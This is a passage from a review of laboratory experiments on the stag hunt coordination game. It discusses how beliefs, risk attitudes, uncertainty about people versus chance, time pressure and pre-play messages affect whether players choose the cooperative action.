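Cautious players have a reason to move their answers toward 50, because answering 50 guarantees 75% of the prize. A player with square-root utility who is 90% sure does best to answer about 83. The scale is also confusing. The instructions describe 0 as having no confidence in the guess, but in the formula, 0 means certainty that the guess is wrong, so a player with no idea should answer 50.

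Researchers can measure second-order beliefs with the same rule, by asking players what they think their partner expects them to do.

### What stag hunters and hare hunters expected

The most detailed experiment of this kind is reported in *Which Expectations to Follow* (Neumann, Bengart and Vogt, 2023). The researchers recruited 151 people, mostly students, at the University of Magdeburg and had each play one stag hunt with an anonymous partner. The payoffs were the same as in the 2009 experiment, but in points worth 6 cents each, so each player earned €12 if both chose stag. Participants also stated their first- and second-order beliefs, and then chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. The researchers excluded nine people who switched back and forth between the lotteries, since their answers gave no clear threshold.

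Of the remaining 142 participants, 83% hunted stag. The median stag hunter put the chance that their partner would hunt stag at 90%, while the median hare hunter put it at 40%. The two groups had almost the same lottery thresholds.

Neumann and colleagues then estimated how the probability of hunting hare depended on each player's belief and lottery threshold. Belief had a strong and highly significant effect. More cautious players were slightly more likely to hunt hare, as theory predicts, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.31).

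The researchers compared the two influences by dividing up the model's pseudo-R², which measures how much better the model fits than one that gives everyone the same probability. The pseudo-R² was 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a good deal of people's behaviour remained unexplained. First-order beliefs accounted for about 94% of the improvement in fit and risk attitude for about 6%.

About 77% of the players made the best reply to the belief they had stated, more than if they had chosen at random. But predicting that everyone would hunt stag would have been right more often, for 83% of the players. Only 24 players hunted hare, so the description of hare hunters is based on a small group.

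The 2009 experiment had similar results, with 58% of participants hunting stag. The median belief was 0.8 among stag hunters and 0.3 among hare hunters, a significant difference. The median lottery threshold was 0.70 among stag hunters and 0.75 among hare hunters, so the hare hunters were slightly more cautious, but this difference was not significant.

These differences in belief can't come from knowing more about the partner, since everyone within an experiment faced an anonymous partner from the same pool. In the later experiment, the stag hunters were roughly right and the hare hunters were far too pessimistic. There, 83% of partners hunted stag, so hunting stag earned 166 points on average and hunting hare earned only 125. In the earlier experiment, where the payoffs differed only in scale, the stag hunters were too optimistic. Since 58% of partners hunted stag, hunting stag earned 117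 eurocents on average and hunting hare earned 133.

### What players think is expected of them

The two groups' median second-order beliefs were again 0.9 and 0.4. Neumann and colleagues found that second-order beliefs predicted choices better than first-order beliefs, with a pseudo-R² of 0.51 compared with 0.38. They suggest that a campaign to get people to wear masks, for instance, might work better if it changed what people think others expect them to do, as well as what they expect others to do.

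The evidence for this difference is thin. The two kinds of belief are correlated at 0.81, so the researchers had to put them into separate models. They tested the gap by resampling the data, which gave the first-order model a "standard error interval" of 0.28 to 0.48. That interval excludes 0.51, but if it extends one standard error on each side, as its name suggests, the usual 95% interval would be about 0.18 to 0.58, which includes 0.51.

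A player who cares only about their own points should use second-order beliefs, meaning beliefs about what the partner expects them to do, only to predict what the partner will do. If Ann knows that Ben will hunt stag, his expectations of her don't affect her earnings. They may still matter to her if she would feel bad about letting him down, since he gets nothing when he hunts stag alone. Players' second-order beliefs may also match their choices simply because someone who has just hunted stag finds it hard to imagine that the partner expected anything else.

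### Do beliefs cause the choice?

The same worry applies, less severely, to first-order beliefs. In Neumann and Vogt's experiment, 86% of the players predicted that their partner would choose the same action as they had. Players who chose stag may have done so because they expected their partner to choose it too. But they may also have chosen it for another reason and then assumed that other people were like them, or given an answer that would make their choice look sensible.

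In the 2009 experiment, players always chose first and stated their beliefs afterwards. Neumann and colleagues tested whether this order mattered by using four different orders. One of six comparisons between them showed a significant difference. First-order beliefs had an effect on choices that was 11 percentage points larger among people who stated both kinds of belief before choosing than among one of the groups who chose first. If people mainly invented beliefs to justify their choices, the effect should be larger among those who chose first. However, one significant result in six could easily be chance, and people who have just written down a prediction may feel obliged to act on it.

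A better test is to change what people believe and see whether their choices change too. Büyükboyacı Hanay (2013), in *Essays on Contests, Coordination Games, and Matching*, did this by telling players how cautious their partner was. The experiment, later published as *Risk attitudes and the stag-hunt game* (2014), had 50 students from the California Institute of Technology. Players earned 77 units each if both hunted stag, 2 for hunting stag alone, and 57 for hunting hare whatever the partner did, with 8 units worth a dollar. Someone who cares only about the expected number of units does better hunting stag if the probability that their partner will too is above 0.73. Büyükboyacı Hanay calculated that this threshold ranges from 0.59 for the most risk-loving players to 0.94 for the most cautious.

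The experiment had three stages:

1. Each player completed a price list with ten rows, which gave a measure of risk attitude. The riskier lottery paid 77 or 2, like hunting stag.
2. Each player chose stag or hare ten times, against possible partners with ten different results on the price list. Only the choice that applied to the player's real partner counted.
3. Each player learned the real partner's result and chose between two ways of winning 16 units. One paid out if the partner had hunted hare, and the other was a lottery whose chance of winning rose from 10% to 100%.

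The third stage measures beliefs in a way that, unlike the quadratic scoring rule, is not distorted by attitudes to risk. The bet that the partner hunted hare and the lottery offer the same prize, so a player should take whichever is more likely to pay. Someone who switches to the lottery when its chance reaches 50% must think there is a 40% to 50% chance that the partner hunted hare.

Players hunted stag 53% of the time against risk-loving partners and 26% of the time against risk-averse ones. Their own risk attitude had no detectable effect on their choices. About 42% of players hunted stag with bolder partners and hare with more cautious ones. Another 32% always hunted hare, 16% always hunted stag, and the remaining 10% showed no clear pattern.

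Oddly, many of these players expected a dislike of risk to stop others from hunting stag, although their own dislike of risk had no visible effect on their choices. If everyone is like them, they were wrong to treat a cautious partner as a likely hare hunter. The information may still have helped them choose, because a partner who expects a cautious player to hunt hare has good reason to hunt hare too.

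Even with the information, only three of the 25 pairs both hunted stag. Ten pairs both hunted hare, and in the other twelve one player hunted stag and the other hare. Most players were risk averse, so most of those who paid attention to the information hunted hare. The design may exaggerate the effect of information, because people who are asked the same question ten times with one detail changed may conclude that the detail is supposed to matter.

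Two other experiments gave players information about their partner. Marta's student thesis at Universitas Gadjah Mada in Indonesia, *Studi Stag Hunt Game dengan Mempertimbangkan Informasi Risk Attitude Lawan*, found that players changed their strategies when they learned their partner's risk attitude, but coordination was still poor unless both players were risk loving. In *Collaboration and Gender Focality in Stag Hunt Bargaining*, Guarin and Babin (2021) told some of their 545 online workers whether their partner was a man or a woman. About 90% hunted stag, which the instructions called "work together", but men did so less often when they knew their partner was also a man. Workers' guesses about how their partner felt about risk had no meaningful effect, since such guesses can't change much when nine in ten partners cooperate.

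### Patience, intelligence and caution

Patience and intelligence might also matter in a repeated game. Hunting stag in an early round risks earning nothing, but it can make the partner more confident about hunting stag later. Patient people should be more willing to take that risk, and intelligent people might see the benefit sooner. Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel (2011), in *Patience and coordination in the repeated stag hunt*, tested both ideas with 167 participants at George Mason University. Each played ten rounds with the same partner. A shared stag was worth 75 cents, a failed hunt nothing, and a hare 50 cents, so hunting stag had the higher expected payoff in a single round only if the probability that the partner would hunt stag was above 0.67.

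The researchers measured risk attitude with 20 choices between lotteries, and patience by asking people to choose between $10 the next day and a larger sum a week later. They measured cognitive ability with Raven's matrices, a test in which people pick the missing piece of a pattern. The estimates below for each trait control for the other two, as well as for personality, age and sex.

| One standard deviation more of | Change in how often a player hunted stag | Standard error |
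|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take risks | +0.3 percentage points | 3.4 |
| Patience | +4.6 percentage points | 3.0 |
| Cognitive ability | −0.1 percentage points | 3.1 |

None of these effects is significant. But when both players in a pair were one standard deviation more patient, they both hunted stag 15 percentage points more often and earned $1.20 more in total over the ten rounds.

Al-Ubaydli and colleagues attribute the difference between players and pairs to persistence. Patient players hunted stag only slightly more often, but they switched less. Players who had hunted stag with a partner hunted it again 96% of the time, compared with 51% for those who had hunted it alone, so a partner who switches back and forth can easily ruin a good start. The explanation is sensible, but the 15-point estimate has a standard error of about 7 and is only just significant at the usual level.

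The design may have hidden an effect of risk attitude. After each round, players learned only their own earnings. Hare always earned 50 cents, so only players who chose stag could tell what their partner had done. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues point out that this makes stag safer in a repeated game than in a single round.

Gender is an unreliable proxy for risk attitude. In Al-Ubaydli and colleagues' experiment at George Mason, men were more willing than women to take risks with lotteries and chose stag more often, by an estimated 14 percentage points, but the risk measure did not explain this gap. In Guarin and Babin's experiment, women chose stag about 8 percentage points more often than men.

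### Studies that do find an effect of risk attitude

Other researchers have found that cautious people are less likely to hunt stag. Heinemann and colleagues found that people who avoided risk in lotteries also tended to avoid it in coordination games. In *How Large Looms the Ghost of the Past?*, Al-Ubaydli found that more risk-averse players hunted stag less often in a three-round game, although that study, unlike a later one, did not control for other traits.

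*Risk preferences, responsibility, and self-monitoring in a Stag Hunt* (2017) found that risk-averse people made risky choices less often than risk-loving people in a series of games. Responsibility for another person's earnings seemed to make cautious players more cautious and bold players bolder. "High self-monitors", people who pay close attention to the impression they make, were the most likely to change their choice when they became responsible for someone else, and they tended to change it to match their own taste for risk. Self-monitoring, which hardly matters when people choose for themselves, may therefore matter more when they choose for others.

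Two other studies often cited on the same side give it little support. Neumann and colleagues cite *Playing safe in coordination games* (Schmidt, Shupp and colleagues, 2003) as evidence that risk-averse players avoid strategic uncertainty, but that experiment varied risk dominance, which is a property of the payoffs. As Neumann and Vogt note, its measure of riskiness does not capture any player's preferences. Neumann and colleagues also say that Guarin and Babin found a small but statistically significant effect. Guarin and Babin, who had each worker pick one of five gambles, write only that risk preference "is not a strong predictor".

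### Why a real effect could be hard to see

Measurement error is one reason for doubt. Kos (2012), in *Behavioral Determinants of Play in a Stag-Hunt Coordination Game*, compared several measures of risk attitude in 216 students at the University of Michigan. The students played with two neighbours in a network, earning $4 each if both hunted stag, $1 for a failed hunt and $3 for a hare. Afterwards they made 15 choices between a gamble and a sure payment, rated their general willingness to take risks, and rated how likely they were to do things such as chase a tornado or bet a day's income.

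None of these measures predicted who hunted stag in the first round. Students who took more of the gambles were, if anything, less likely to do so. The measures also hardly agreed with one another, so if one of them captures the attitude that matters in a stag hunt, the others probably don't. The number of gambles a student took had a correlation of 0.02 with the general self-rating and −0.06 with the overall questionnaire score, though the self-rating and the questionnaire score were moderately correlated, at 0.40.

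This kind of error makes real relationships look weaker than they are. If only a quarter of the variation in a lottery score reflected a lasting attitude, the observed correlation with stag hunting would be half the true one. Questions about beliefs have an advantage because they concern the game the person is playing. Broader questions about other people predict choices less well. Kos also asked whether most people can be trusted, and the answers did not predict stag hunting either.

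Even a perfect measure of risk attitude might show only a small effect, because people's thresholds differ much less than their beliefs. In the lottery table above, roughly three quarters of the participants switched between 60% and 80%. A player who thinks the partner is 90% likely to hunt stag should hunt stag whether their threshold is 0.65 or 0.79, and a player who thinks the chance is 40% should hunt hare with either threshold. Risk attitude can change the decision only for people whose beliefs fall between the two thresholds. It should therefore matter more when most people are about 70% sure that their partner will hunt stag than when some are confident of it and others think it unlikely.

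The George Mason results are compatible with an effect of this modest size. The researchers estimate that the average participant would need to be about 77% sure that the partner will hunt stag before doing the same, while someone one standard deviation more willing to take risks would need to be 71% sure. If beliefs were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, that difference would raise stag hunting by about 7 percentage points. The estimated increase was 0.3 points, with a margin of error of almost 7 points, so the experiment can barely rule out the full effect. The Magdeburg and Caltech experiments had even fewer participants.

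Comparing people also can't reveal a dislike of risk that they all share. If everyone needed to be 75% sure instead of 65% sure that others would hunt stag, stag hunting could fall a lot, even though risk attitude would explain none of the differences between players.

Neumann and colleagues acknowledge that risk attitudes could have a larger effect when people play for more money. In their experiment, a shared stag was worth €12, compared with €2 in the 2009 experiment, and risk attitude still did not predict choices. But €12 is still too little to worry many people, and the larger prize may have made stag more attractive in other ways.

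Caution might also affect choices through beliefs. A cautious person may assume that others are cautious too, and so expect fewer of them to hunt stag. Neumann and colleagues found a weak correlation of this kind (−0.20), in which people with higher lottery thresholds thought their partner less likely to hunt stag. (The paper's text gives the opposite direction, but that contradicts its definition of the threshold.) In a model that includes both beliefs and risk attitude, this indirect influence would count as an effect of beliefs. It would be small, since risk attitude accounts for only about 4% of the variation in beliefs.

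Some of that link may come from the payment method instead. Most people in this experiment were fairly sure that their partner would hunt stag, so a cautious person who moved their answer towards 50 to secure a safer payment would have appeared less confident. Players were also paid for both the game and the prediction, so a cautious stag hunter could insure against the partner hunting hare by stating a lower belief that they would hunt stag.

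Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues study how people feel about depending on another person instead of a die, which none of the lottery tasks shows. They compare the certainty equivalent of playing a stag hunt to that of lotteries with the same payoffs.

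## Experiments that compare uncertainty about people with uncertainty about chance

A player who hunts hare may dislike depending on a stranger, or may think the stranger is unlikely to hunt stag. To tell these reasons apart, researchers keep the payoffs and the odds the same and change only whether a person or a random device decides the outcome. If people then choose differently, the reason must be how they feel about depending on someone. The payoffs are easy to match, but the odds are harder because nobody knows exactly how likely a stranger is to hunt stag. The experiments differ mainly in how they deal with this.

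### Pricing a game like a lottery

Heinemann and colleagues gave four lists of ten choices to 174 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. In each row, the students chose between a safe amount, which rose from €1.50 to €15 down the list, and an uncertain option worth €15 or nothing. On one list, the uncertain option paid out if a die landed on 3 or higher. On the other three, it paid out if at least one third, two thirds or all of the other members of the student's group also chose it, depending on the list. When everyone must choose it, each row is a stag hunt for several players, with the safe amount as the hare. Another 86 people, mostly members of the high-IQ society Mensa, made the same choices for smaller amounts at a meeting in Cologne.

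About nine in ten people switched from the uncertain option to the safe amount at most once on each list. The switching point showed roughly how much the lottery or the game was worth to them.

People who were more cautious in the lottery also tended to be more cautious in the games, and this link was significant in all three cities. In Frankfurt, each extra row in which a student chose the lottery went with about half an extra row of choosing the uncertain option in each game. Whether people valued a game above or below the lottery depended on how many others had to choose the uncertain option for it to pay off. In Frankfurt, 55% valued the game more highly than the lottery when it required a third of the others, but 76% valued it less highly when it required all of them.

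The global-games argument predicts that a player who cares only about expected money will choose the uncertain option as long as the safe amount is below

15 × (1 − (K − 1)/N)

where N is the size of the group and K is how many members must choose the option, including the player. For a group of four that needs everyone, this is €3.75, so the player should choose the uncertain option in two of the ten rows. The table compares such predictions with what Frankfurt students did, and with what would have earned the most on average against the other students there.

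| Group size | Others needed | Rows in which students chose the uncertain option | Global-games prediction | Most profitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | one third | 6.2 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | two thirds | 4.4 | 4 or 5 | 4 |
| 4 | all | 3.3 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | one third | 6.2 | 6 or 7 | 7 |
| 10 | two thirds | 4.4 | 3 or 4 | 3 |
| 10 | all | 2.7 | 0 or 1 | 0 |

The predictions are quite good, but students responded less to the difficulty of the task than the theory says they should. They were too willing to rely on the group when success required everyone. Four randomly chosen Frankfurt students would all have relied on the group only 37% of the time, even when the safe amount was €1.50.

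In the version published in 2009, Heinemann and colleagues fitted two global games to the choices. Players have private information about the payoffs in one game and about their own risk aversion in the other. Both models described behaviour well, but the Nash equilibria did not. This test is more lenient than the one in the table, because the researchers estimated the models' parameters from the same choices.

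The chance of success also varied by city, although the formula gives the same prediction for every city. In a group of seven, where success needed two thirds of the others to choose the risky option and the safe amount was €7.50, the chance was 13% in Frankfurt, 68% in Cologne and 83% in Barcelona.

Heinemann and colleagues also used the lottery choices to infer what people believed about the others. When success required everyone to join in, 70% of Frankfurt students seemed to overestimate the chance of success. When it required only a third of the others, 46% seemed to underestimate the chance and 23% to overestimate it. A general dislike of depending on people would look like underestimation in every game, so it can't explain both results.

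*Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes* (Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues, including Heinemann, 2022) points out a flaw in this method, though. The safe amount is part of the game, so raising it makes the safe choice more tempting for the other players as well. Each row is therefore a different game with different odds, and the switching point doesn't measure how much money any one game is worth to a player. It can't show whether that player dislikes uncertainty about people as such.

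### Telling players the odds

In *Social Interaction Promotes Risk Taking in a Stag Hunt Game*, Bolton, Feldhaus and Ockenfels (2016) asked players what they would do for every possible chance that their partner would hunt stag. Hunting stag paid €11 if the partner did the same and €1 otherwise, while hunting hare always paid €7. A player who cares only about expected money should therefore hunt stag if the chance that the partner does so is above 60%.

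The experiment had three versions, each with 48 players whose choices the researchers analysed:

- A person decided. Sixteen potential partners chose between stag and hare. Each player then said what they would do if none of the 16 had chosen stag, if one had, and so on up to all 16. The computer paired the player with one of the 16 at random.
- A lottery decided for a partner. The partner received the payoffs but had no say in the choice. Players again gave an answer for every chance from 0/16 to 16/16.
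- A lottery decided, and there was no partner.

If 12 of the 16 potential partners chose stag, the chance of meeting a stag hunter was 75%, the same as in a lottery with 12 winning tickets out of 16. Players therefore had no reason to trust people less than the lottery.

| | Person decided | Lottery decided for a partner | Lottery decided, no partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance players required before hunting stag | 64% | 75% | 80% |
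| Hunted stag if the chance was 9/16 | 44% | 17% | 5% |
| Hunted stag if the chance was 12/16 | 73% | 46% | 41% |

Players accepted worse odds from a person than from a lottery. The 11-point gap between the first two columns is statistically significant, but the 5-point gap between the two lottery versions is not. The 11-point gap is also large enough to matter in practice, since the share of partners who hunted stag ranged from 9/16 to 12/16 across the sessions.

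A few players seemed to ignore the odds. Five of the 48 with a human partner said they would hunt stag even if none of the 16 had, which would have cost them €6 and given their partner nothing. Only one of the 48 did this when a lottery decided for a partner. Bolton and colleagues left such players out of the average thresholds, but found including them did not change the conclusions.

### Why trust games give the opposite result

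This result is surprising because earlier experiments had found the opposite in the trust game. In that game, one player decides whether to invest, which increases the total money. If they invest, the other player decides how to divide the money and can keep most of it. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), who pioneered the method of comparing a person with a lottery at the same odds, found that investors required better odds to invest when a person decided the outcome than when a random device did. They called this "betrayal aversion", and other researchers have since found it in several countries.

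Bolton and colleagues considered two kinds of disappointment that could cause betrayal aversion. People may hate it when someone gains at their expense. This can't happen in the study's stag hunt, where a partner who hunts hare never earns more than they would have earned from a shared stag. Alternatively, people may hate it when another person's choice leaves them with less than they had hoped for. If so, participants should have required better odds from people than from chance in the stag hunt too, but they accepted worse odds from people.

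Bolton and colleagues prefer an explanation based on how people think. In *Social Context and Behavior under Uncertainty*, a doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, Feldhaus (2016) argues that a game with shared interests puts people in a trusting frame of mind, which makes a 70% chance seem more reassuring. A game with conflicting interests makes them suspicious, so the same chance seems less safe. The idea comes from psychological experiments in which distrust made people more likely to consider that what they had been told might be false.

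This could explain both results, but the experiment included neither a measure of frame of mind nor a trust game. The comparison is also between studies with different payoffs. An investor in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game needed a 29% chance of a trustworthy partner for the investment to be worthwhile on average, compared with 60% in this experiment.

Another experiment by Butler and Miller (2015) suggests that intentions matter. According to Feldhaus, one player had to choose without knowing which option would betray the other. People took more risks when depending on this player than they did with a lottery. So people may not mind depending on a stranger as long as the stranger can't knowingly exploit them. This would explain why betrayal aversion is absent from the stag hunt, though not why people there prefer a person to a lottery.

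A sense of obligation might explain the preference, since players may be more reluctant to let down a partner who took a risk by relying on them. If the partner has chosen stag and the player hunts hare, the partner gets €1 instead of €11. The payoffs are the same when a lottery picks stag for the partner, but then the partner did not choose to take that risk.

"Trust" may also mean different things in the stag hunt and the trust game. Bosworth, in *Social capital and equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, argues that trust plays a distinct role in coordination games, so surveys of trust that fail to predict behaviour in the trust game might still measure something useful.

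### The same amounts in a stag hunt and an entry game

If shared interests make people trusting, they should be more hopeful in a stag hunt than in a game where interests conflict. Bruttel and colleagues compared a stag hunt with a market-entry game, in which two firms, for example, consider opening a shop in a town with room for only one. As in the snowdrift game, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. (Unlike in the snowdrift game, both players are better off if exactly one of them enters than if both hold back.)

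| Game | Riskier action | Safer action |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Hunt stag: €25 if the partner does too, otherwise €5 | Hunt hare: €20 if the partner does too, otherwise €15 |
| Entry game | Enter: €25 if the partner stays out, otherwise €5 | Stay out: €20 if the partner enters, otherwise €15 |

The amounts are the same in both games, so in each one the riskier action is better on average if the chance of getting €25 is above 60%.

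The researchers recruited 228 people in Berlin, nearly all students. Each of them took part in three stages:

1. They priced 22 lotteries, which paid either €5 or €25, or either €15 or €20. The chance of the higher amount ranged from 0% to 100%.
2. They priced one lottery of each kind without knowing the odds, and guessed what the odds were.
3. They played both games with anonymous partners. In each, they chose an action, guessed how many of ten other participants would choose each action, and priced both actions.

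A price was the smallest sure payment a person would accept instead of the lottery or the game. The computer drew a random amount of up to €30 and paid it if it was at least as high as the stated price. Otherwise, the person played the lottery or game. People had no reason to lie, because the price determined only whether they received the random amount, not its size. A player's price also had no effect on the partner, which avoids the flaw in the earlier method.

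Someone who thinks that seven in ten people will hunt stag can now be compared with themselves. If they ask for less money to give up hunting stag than to give up a lottery with a 70% chance of €25, something about the game makes it less attractive to them. Bruttel and colleagues separated two possible reasons with this formula:

value of the chosen action = (π + α) × u(higher payoff) + (1 − π − α) × u(lower payoff) − δ

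Here π is the stated chance of the higher payoff, and u converts money into utility, based on the person's lottery prices. Optimism, α, is the extra weight the person gives to the higher payoff. Aversion, δ, is how much they dislike the source of the uncertainty, whatever the odds.

Suppose a risk-neutral player thinks the partner is 70% likely to hunt stag. Hunting stag is then worth €19 and hunting hare €16.50. If the player is pessimistic, with α = −0.1, stag falls to €17, but hare rises to €17 because the player gives more weight to the partner hunting hare. If the player instead dislikes depending on people enough to value each action €2 less, stag is again worth €17, but hare falls to €14.50. Researchers can therefore use the price the player puts on the action they did not choose to distinguish pessimism from a dislike of depending on people.

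The main analysis included 125 people:

| | Stag hunt | Entry game |
|---|---|---|
| Median optimism (α) | −0.065 | +0.214 |
| Pessimistic / neither / optimistic | 73 / 11 / 41 | 26 / 7 / 92 |
| Averse to the source / neutral / fond of it | 51 / 12 / 62 | 51 / 4 / 70 |

In the stag hunt, the typical player acted as if the chance of the higher payoff was 6.5 percentage points lower than they had said, and in the entry game as if it was 21 points higher. Players had no significant overall preference for or against depending on another person in either game, though some liked it and others disliked it.

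These results are hard to reconcile with the idea of a trusting frame of mind, which predicts that people will be hopeful in the stag hunt and suspicious in the entry game. However, competing over a market differs from being betrayed, so the entry game may not cause the kind of suspicion that a trust game does.

The evidence for optimism in the entry game is stronger than the evidence for pessimism in the stag hunt. In the entry game, 80 of 126 people priced their chosen action above the matching lottery and 34 priced it below. In the stag hunt, 45 priced it above and 52 below, which is not a significant difference. The pessimism appears only in the estimates from the formula, and it was not clearly greater than the pessimism people showed about lotteries with unknown odds.

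"Pessimism" is also used unusually here, to mean doubting that one's own choice will bring its higher payoff, so a pessimistic hare hunter gives extra weight to the partner hunting stag. The Barcelona pessimists, by contrast, avoid the worst outcome. In the entry game, four in five people stayed out, so entering would have earned about €21 on average and staying out only €16. The optimism in this game may partly come from people justifying their cautious choice to stay out by telling themselves that their partner would enter, even though they did not predict this when asked about others.

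The design also confused many people. Bruttel and colleagues excluded 102 of the 228 participants from the main analysis, mostly because they had asked for less money to give up the action they had chosen than to give up the other one. With these people included, the typical player was still pessimistic in the stag hunt and optimistic in the entry game. Everyone priced the lotteries before playing the games, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the difference between the lotteries and the games.

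In each game, 51 people were averse to the source, but they could be the same 51 or entirely different people, since the main results do not include a correlation between the two games. Of the 125 people, 73 were pessimistic in the stag hunt and 92 were optimistic in the entry game, so at least 40, or about a third, must have been both. For these people, optimism about others depended on the game and was not a fixed trait. Bruttel and colleagues also found no systematic link between these attitudes and personal characteristics.

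The stag hunts of Bolton and Bruttel have the same 60% threshold, but people seemed to welcome a human partner only in Bolton's. A sense of obligation to the partner could explain the difference. In Bolton and colleagues' experiment, a player who chose hare could let a partner down, but in Bruttel and colleagues' experiment, the price a player named could not affect the partner. If people take more risks with a person because they don't want to disappoint them, the effect should disappear when they only have to name a price. The experiments also differ in other ways, such as whether players knew the odds, so a new experiment would have to test this guess.

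Brain scans suggest that uncertainty about people and uncertainty about chance partly overlap. Bruttel and colleagues describe a study by Nagel and co-authors (2018) in which both kinds of game activated a network of brain regions that is also active when people choose between lotteries. The network was most active when players chose the risky action in the entry game. Regions associated with strategic thinking were also active, as one would expect if people must work out the odds before reacting to them.

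### Deciding in ten seconds

If people trust by default in games with shared interests, they should hunt stag more often when they have little time to think. Belloc, Bilancini and colleagues (2017) tested this with 185 students in Rome in *A Social Heuristics Hypothesis for the Stag Hunt*. The social heuristics hypothesis holds that people who decide quickly fall back on habits that usually serve them well in daily life, while people with more time consider the particular situation and may choose differently. The researchers argued that hunting stag is one of these habits because it is the usual convention in everyday life.

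Each student played four stag hunts with different partners and did not learn the results until the end. In four of the eight sessions, students had ten seconds for each choice. They took 8.6 seconds on average, compared with 16.7 seconds for students without a limit.

| Hare | Stag, with partner / alone | Threshold | Hunted stag, no limit | Hunted stag, ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €3 | €4 / €0 | 0.75 | 62% | 66% |
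| €4 | €5 / €1 | 0.75 | 46% | 63% |
| €2.50 | €4 / €0 | 0.625 | 67% | 70% |
| €3.50 | €4 / €0 | 0.875 | 34% | 51% |

Under time pressure, 63% of choices were stag, compared with 52% without it. The difference is only just significant at the usual level. The researchers discarded 29 choices that came too late. If all of these had been hare, the stag rate under time pressure would have been about 58%. However, the researchers also predicted the missing choices from the students' characteristics, and this check supported the original result.

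Time pressure also made students less sensitive to the payoffs. Increasing stag's basin of attraction by 0.1 raised stag hunting by about 14 percentage points without a time limit and by about 7 points with one. The two rates that were already above 60% rose slightly under time pressure, which suggests that hurried students weren't just choosing more randomly. Random choices would also have weakened their response to the payoffs, but would have pushed every rate towards 50%.

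The effect came mainly from students who had never taken part in a laboratory experiment or studied game theory. Among those who had done either, time pressure made no significant difference. Belloc and colleagues had predicted this, because people who know such situations well need less time to make a considered choice.

These results are consistent with trust as a default, but the researchers did not ask the students what they expected their partners to do. Someone in a hurry may look for the largest number in the table, which is always the payoff for a shared stag, without thinking about the partner. This would be the optimist's rule from the Barcelona experiment, and it requires no trust. The researchers also assumed, without measuring it, that stag is the convention in daily life. *Intuition and Deliberation in the Stag Hunt Game* (2019), the journal version, acknowledges that measuring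 this would be difficult, because people may expect one thing in everyday life and another in a laboratory.

Trust may be a default, but hunting stag earned less on average than hunting hare in three of the four games, both with and without the time limit. In the game with the highest threshold, students under time pressure could expect about €2 from hunting stag, compared with a guaranteed €3.50 from hunting hare.

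Quick decisions do not always favour cooperation. *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* describes an experiment with about 1,600 people in social dilemmas, where cooperating benefits the group at a cost to oneself. People under time pressure contributed slightly less than people who had to wait before deciding (6.2 compared with 6.5). A habit of cooperating may be easier to apply in a stag hunt, where cooperating involves no sacrifice if the partner also cooperates.

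This habit can also change quickly. In the repeated games described in *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty*, people cooperated most at the start of each new interaction, then adjusted to what their partner did. The article also cites evidence that people who keep meeting defectors gradually come to defect by intuition, while those who meet cooperators become more inclined to cooperate.

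## Experiments that add messages, reputation or shared history

Each hunter would go for the stag if sure that the other would too. Talking, or learning how the other has behaved before, could reassure them. Most experimenters prevent both, so that choices depend only on the payoffs and on what players already believe. Some have instead let players send messages, see a partner's record or build up a history together, to find out what makes people confident enough to hunt stag.

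### Aumann's case against promises

In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), Robert Aumann argued that when T is above P, a promise to hunt stag is no evidence that the player will keep it. This argument persuaded Harsanyi to give up payoff dominance. In Aumann's game (R = 9, T = 8, P = 7 and S = 0), suppose Ann promises Ben that she will hunt stag. If she means it, she wants him to believe her, because she gets 9 if he hunts stag too and 0 if he doesn't. If she plans to hunt hare, she still wants him to believe her, because she then gets 8 instead of 7.

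Clark and colleagues used three games to test the argument, including the one in which Cooper and colleagues had seen stag hunting disappear:

| Game | R | S | T | P | Threshold | What a hare hunter gains if the partner hunts stag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = P | 1,000 | 0 | 800 | 800 | 0.80 | nothing |
| T > P | 1,000 | 0 | 900 | 700 | 0.875 | 200 |
| T < P | 1,000 | 0 | 700 | 900 | 0.75 | loses 200 |

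Aumann's argument applies only to the middle game, where T > P. When T = P, a hare hunter has no reason to lie, and when T < P, a hare hunter does better by telling the truth.

The economist Joseph Farrell thought that the force of the argument depends on whether people decide what to do before or after sending a message. If Ann decides to hunt hare and then picks a message to suit her, Ben should ignore it. But if she promises to hunt stag before deciding, and expects Ben to believe her, her best reply is to keep the promise. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, considers both views consistent, because the outcome depends on whether people expect others to believe them. He adds that if people find lying even slightly unpleasant, one model of costly messages predicts that the pair will hunt stag.

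### When promises worked

Experiments by Cooper and colleagues, Clark and colleagues, and Charness let players say what they intended to do before each round. The messages were free and non-binding, and players changed partners between rounds. Clark and colleagues had both players send messages at the same time by computer. Charness recruited 252 people in Barcelona and had one player in each pair send a message on paper. T was higher than P in all of his stag hunts (R = 90, T = 80, P = 70, and S = 50, 10 or 0).

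| Experiment | Payoffs | Who sent messages | Pairs that both hunted stag, without → with messages | Players who hunted stag, without → with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | T = P | One player | 0% → 53% | – |
| Cooper and colleagues | T = P | Both players | 0% → 90% | – |
| Clark and colleagues | T = P | Both players | 2% → 70% | 17% → 77% |
| Clark and colleagues | T > P | Both players | 5.5% → 18.5% | 19% → 42% |
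| Charness | T > P | One player | 16% → 86% | 35% → 91% |
| Charness | T > P | One player, after choosing an action | 16% → 38% | 35% → 47% |

(The figures for Cooper and colleagues, which Charness reports, cover the last 11 of 22 rounds.)

The Manchester experiment gave the strongest support to Aumann's prediction. Players promised to hunt stag about equally often in the first two games, in 86% of messages when T = P and 81% when T > P, but they broke their promises much more often in the second. After both partners had promised stag, both hunted it in 137 of 148 cases when T = P, but in only 32 of 130 when T > P.

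In the T > P game, messages may have done harm. They led more people to hunt stag, but many of them hunted alone, and the share of pairs whose choices did not match rose from 27% to 47%. At these rates, players earned about 638 points a round with messages and 649 without them.

Still, players hunted stag more often when both had promised to, doing so half the time, compared with less than a third of the time after any other pair of messages. The two games also have different thresholds, so when T > P, players needed slightly more assurance that their partner would hunt stag. Even this small difference could have helped to move a group towards hare.

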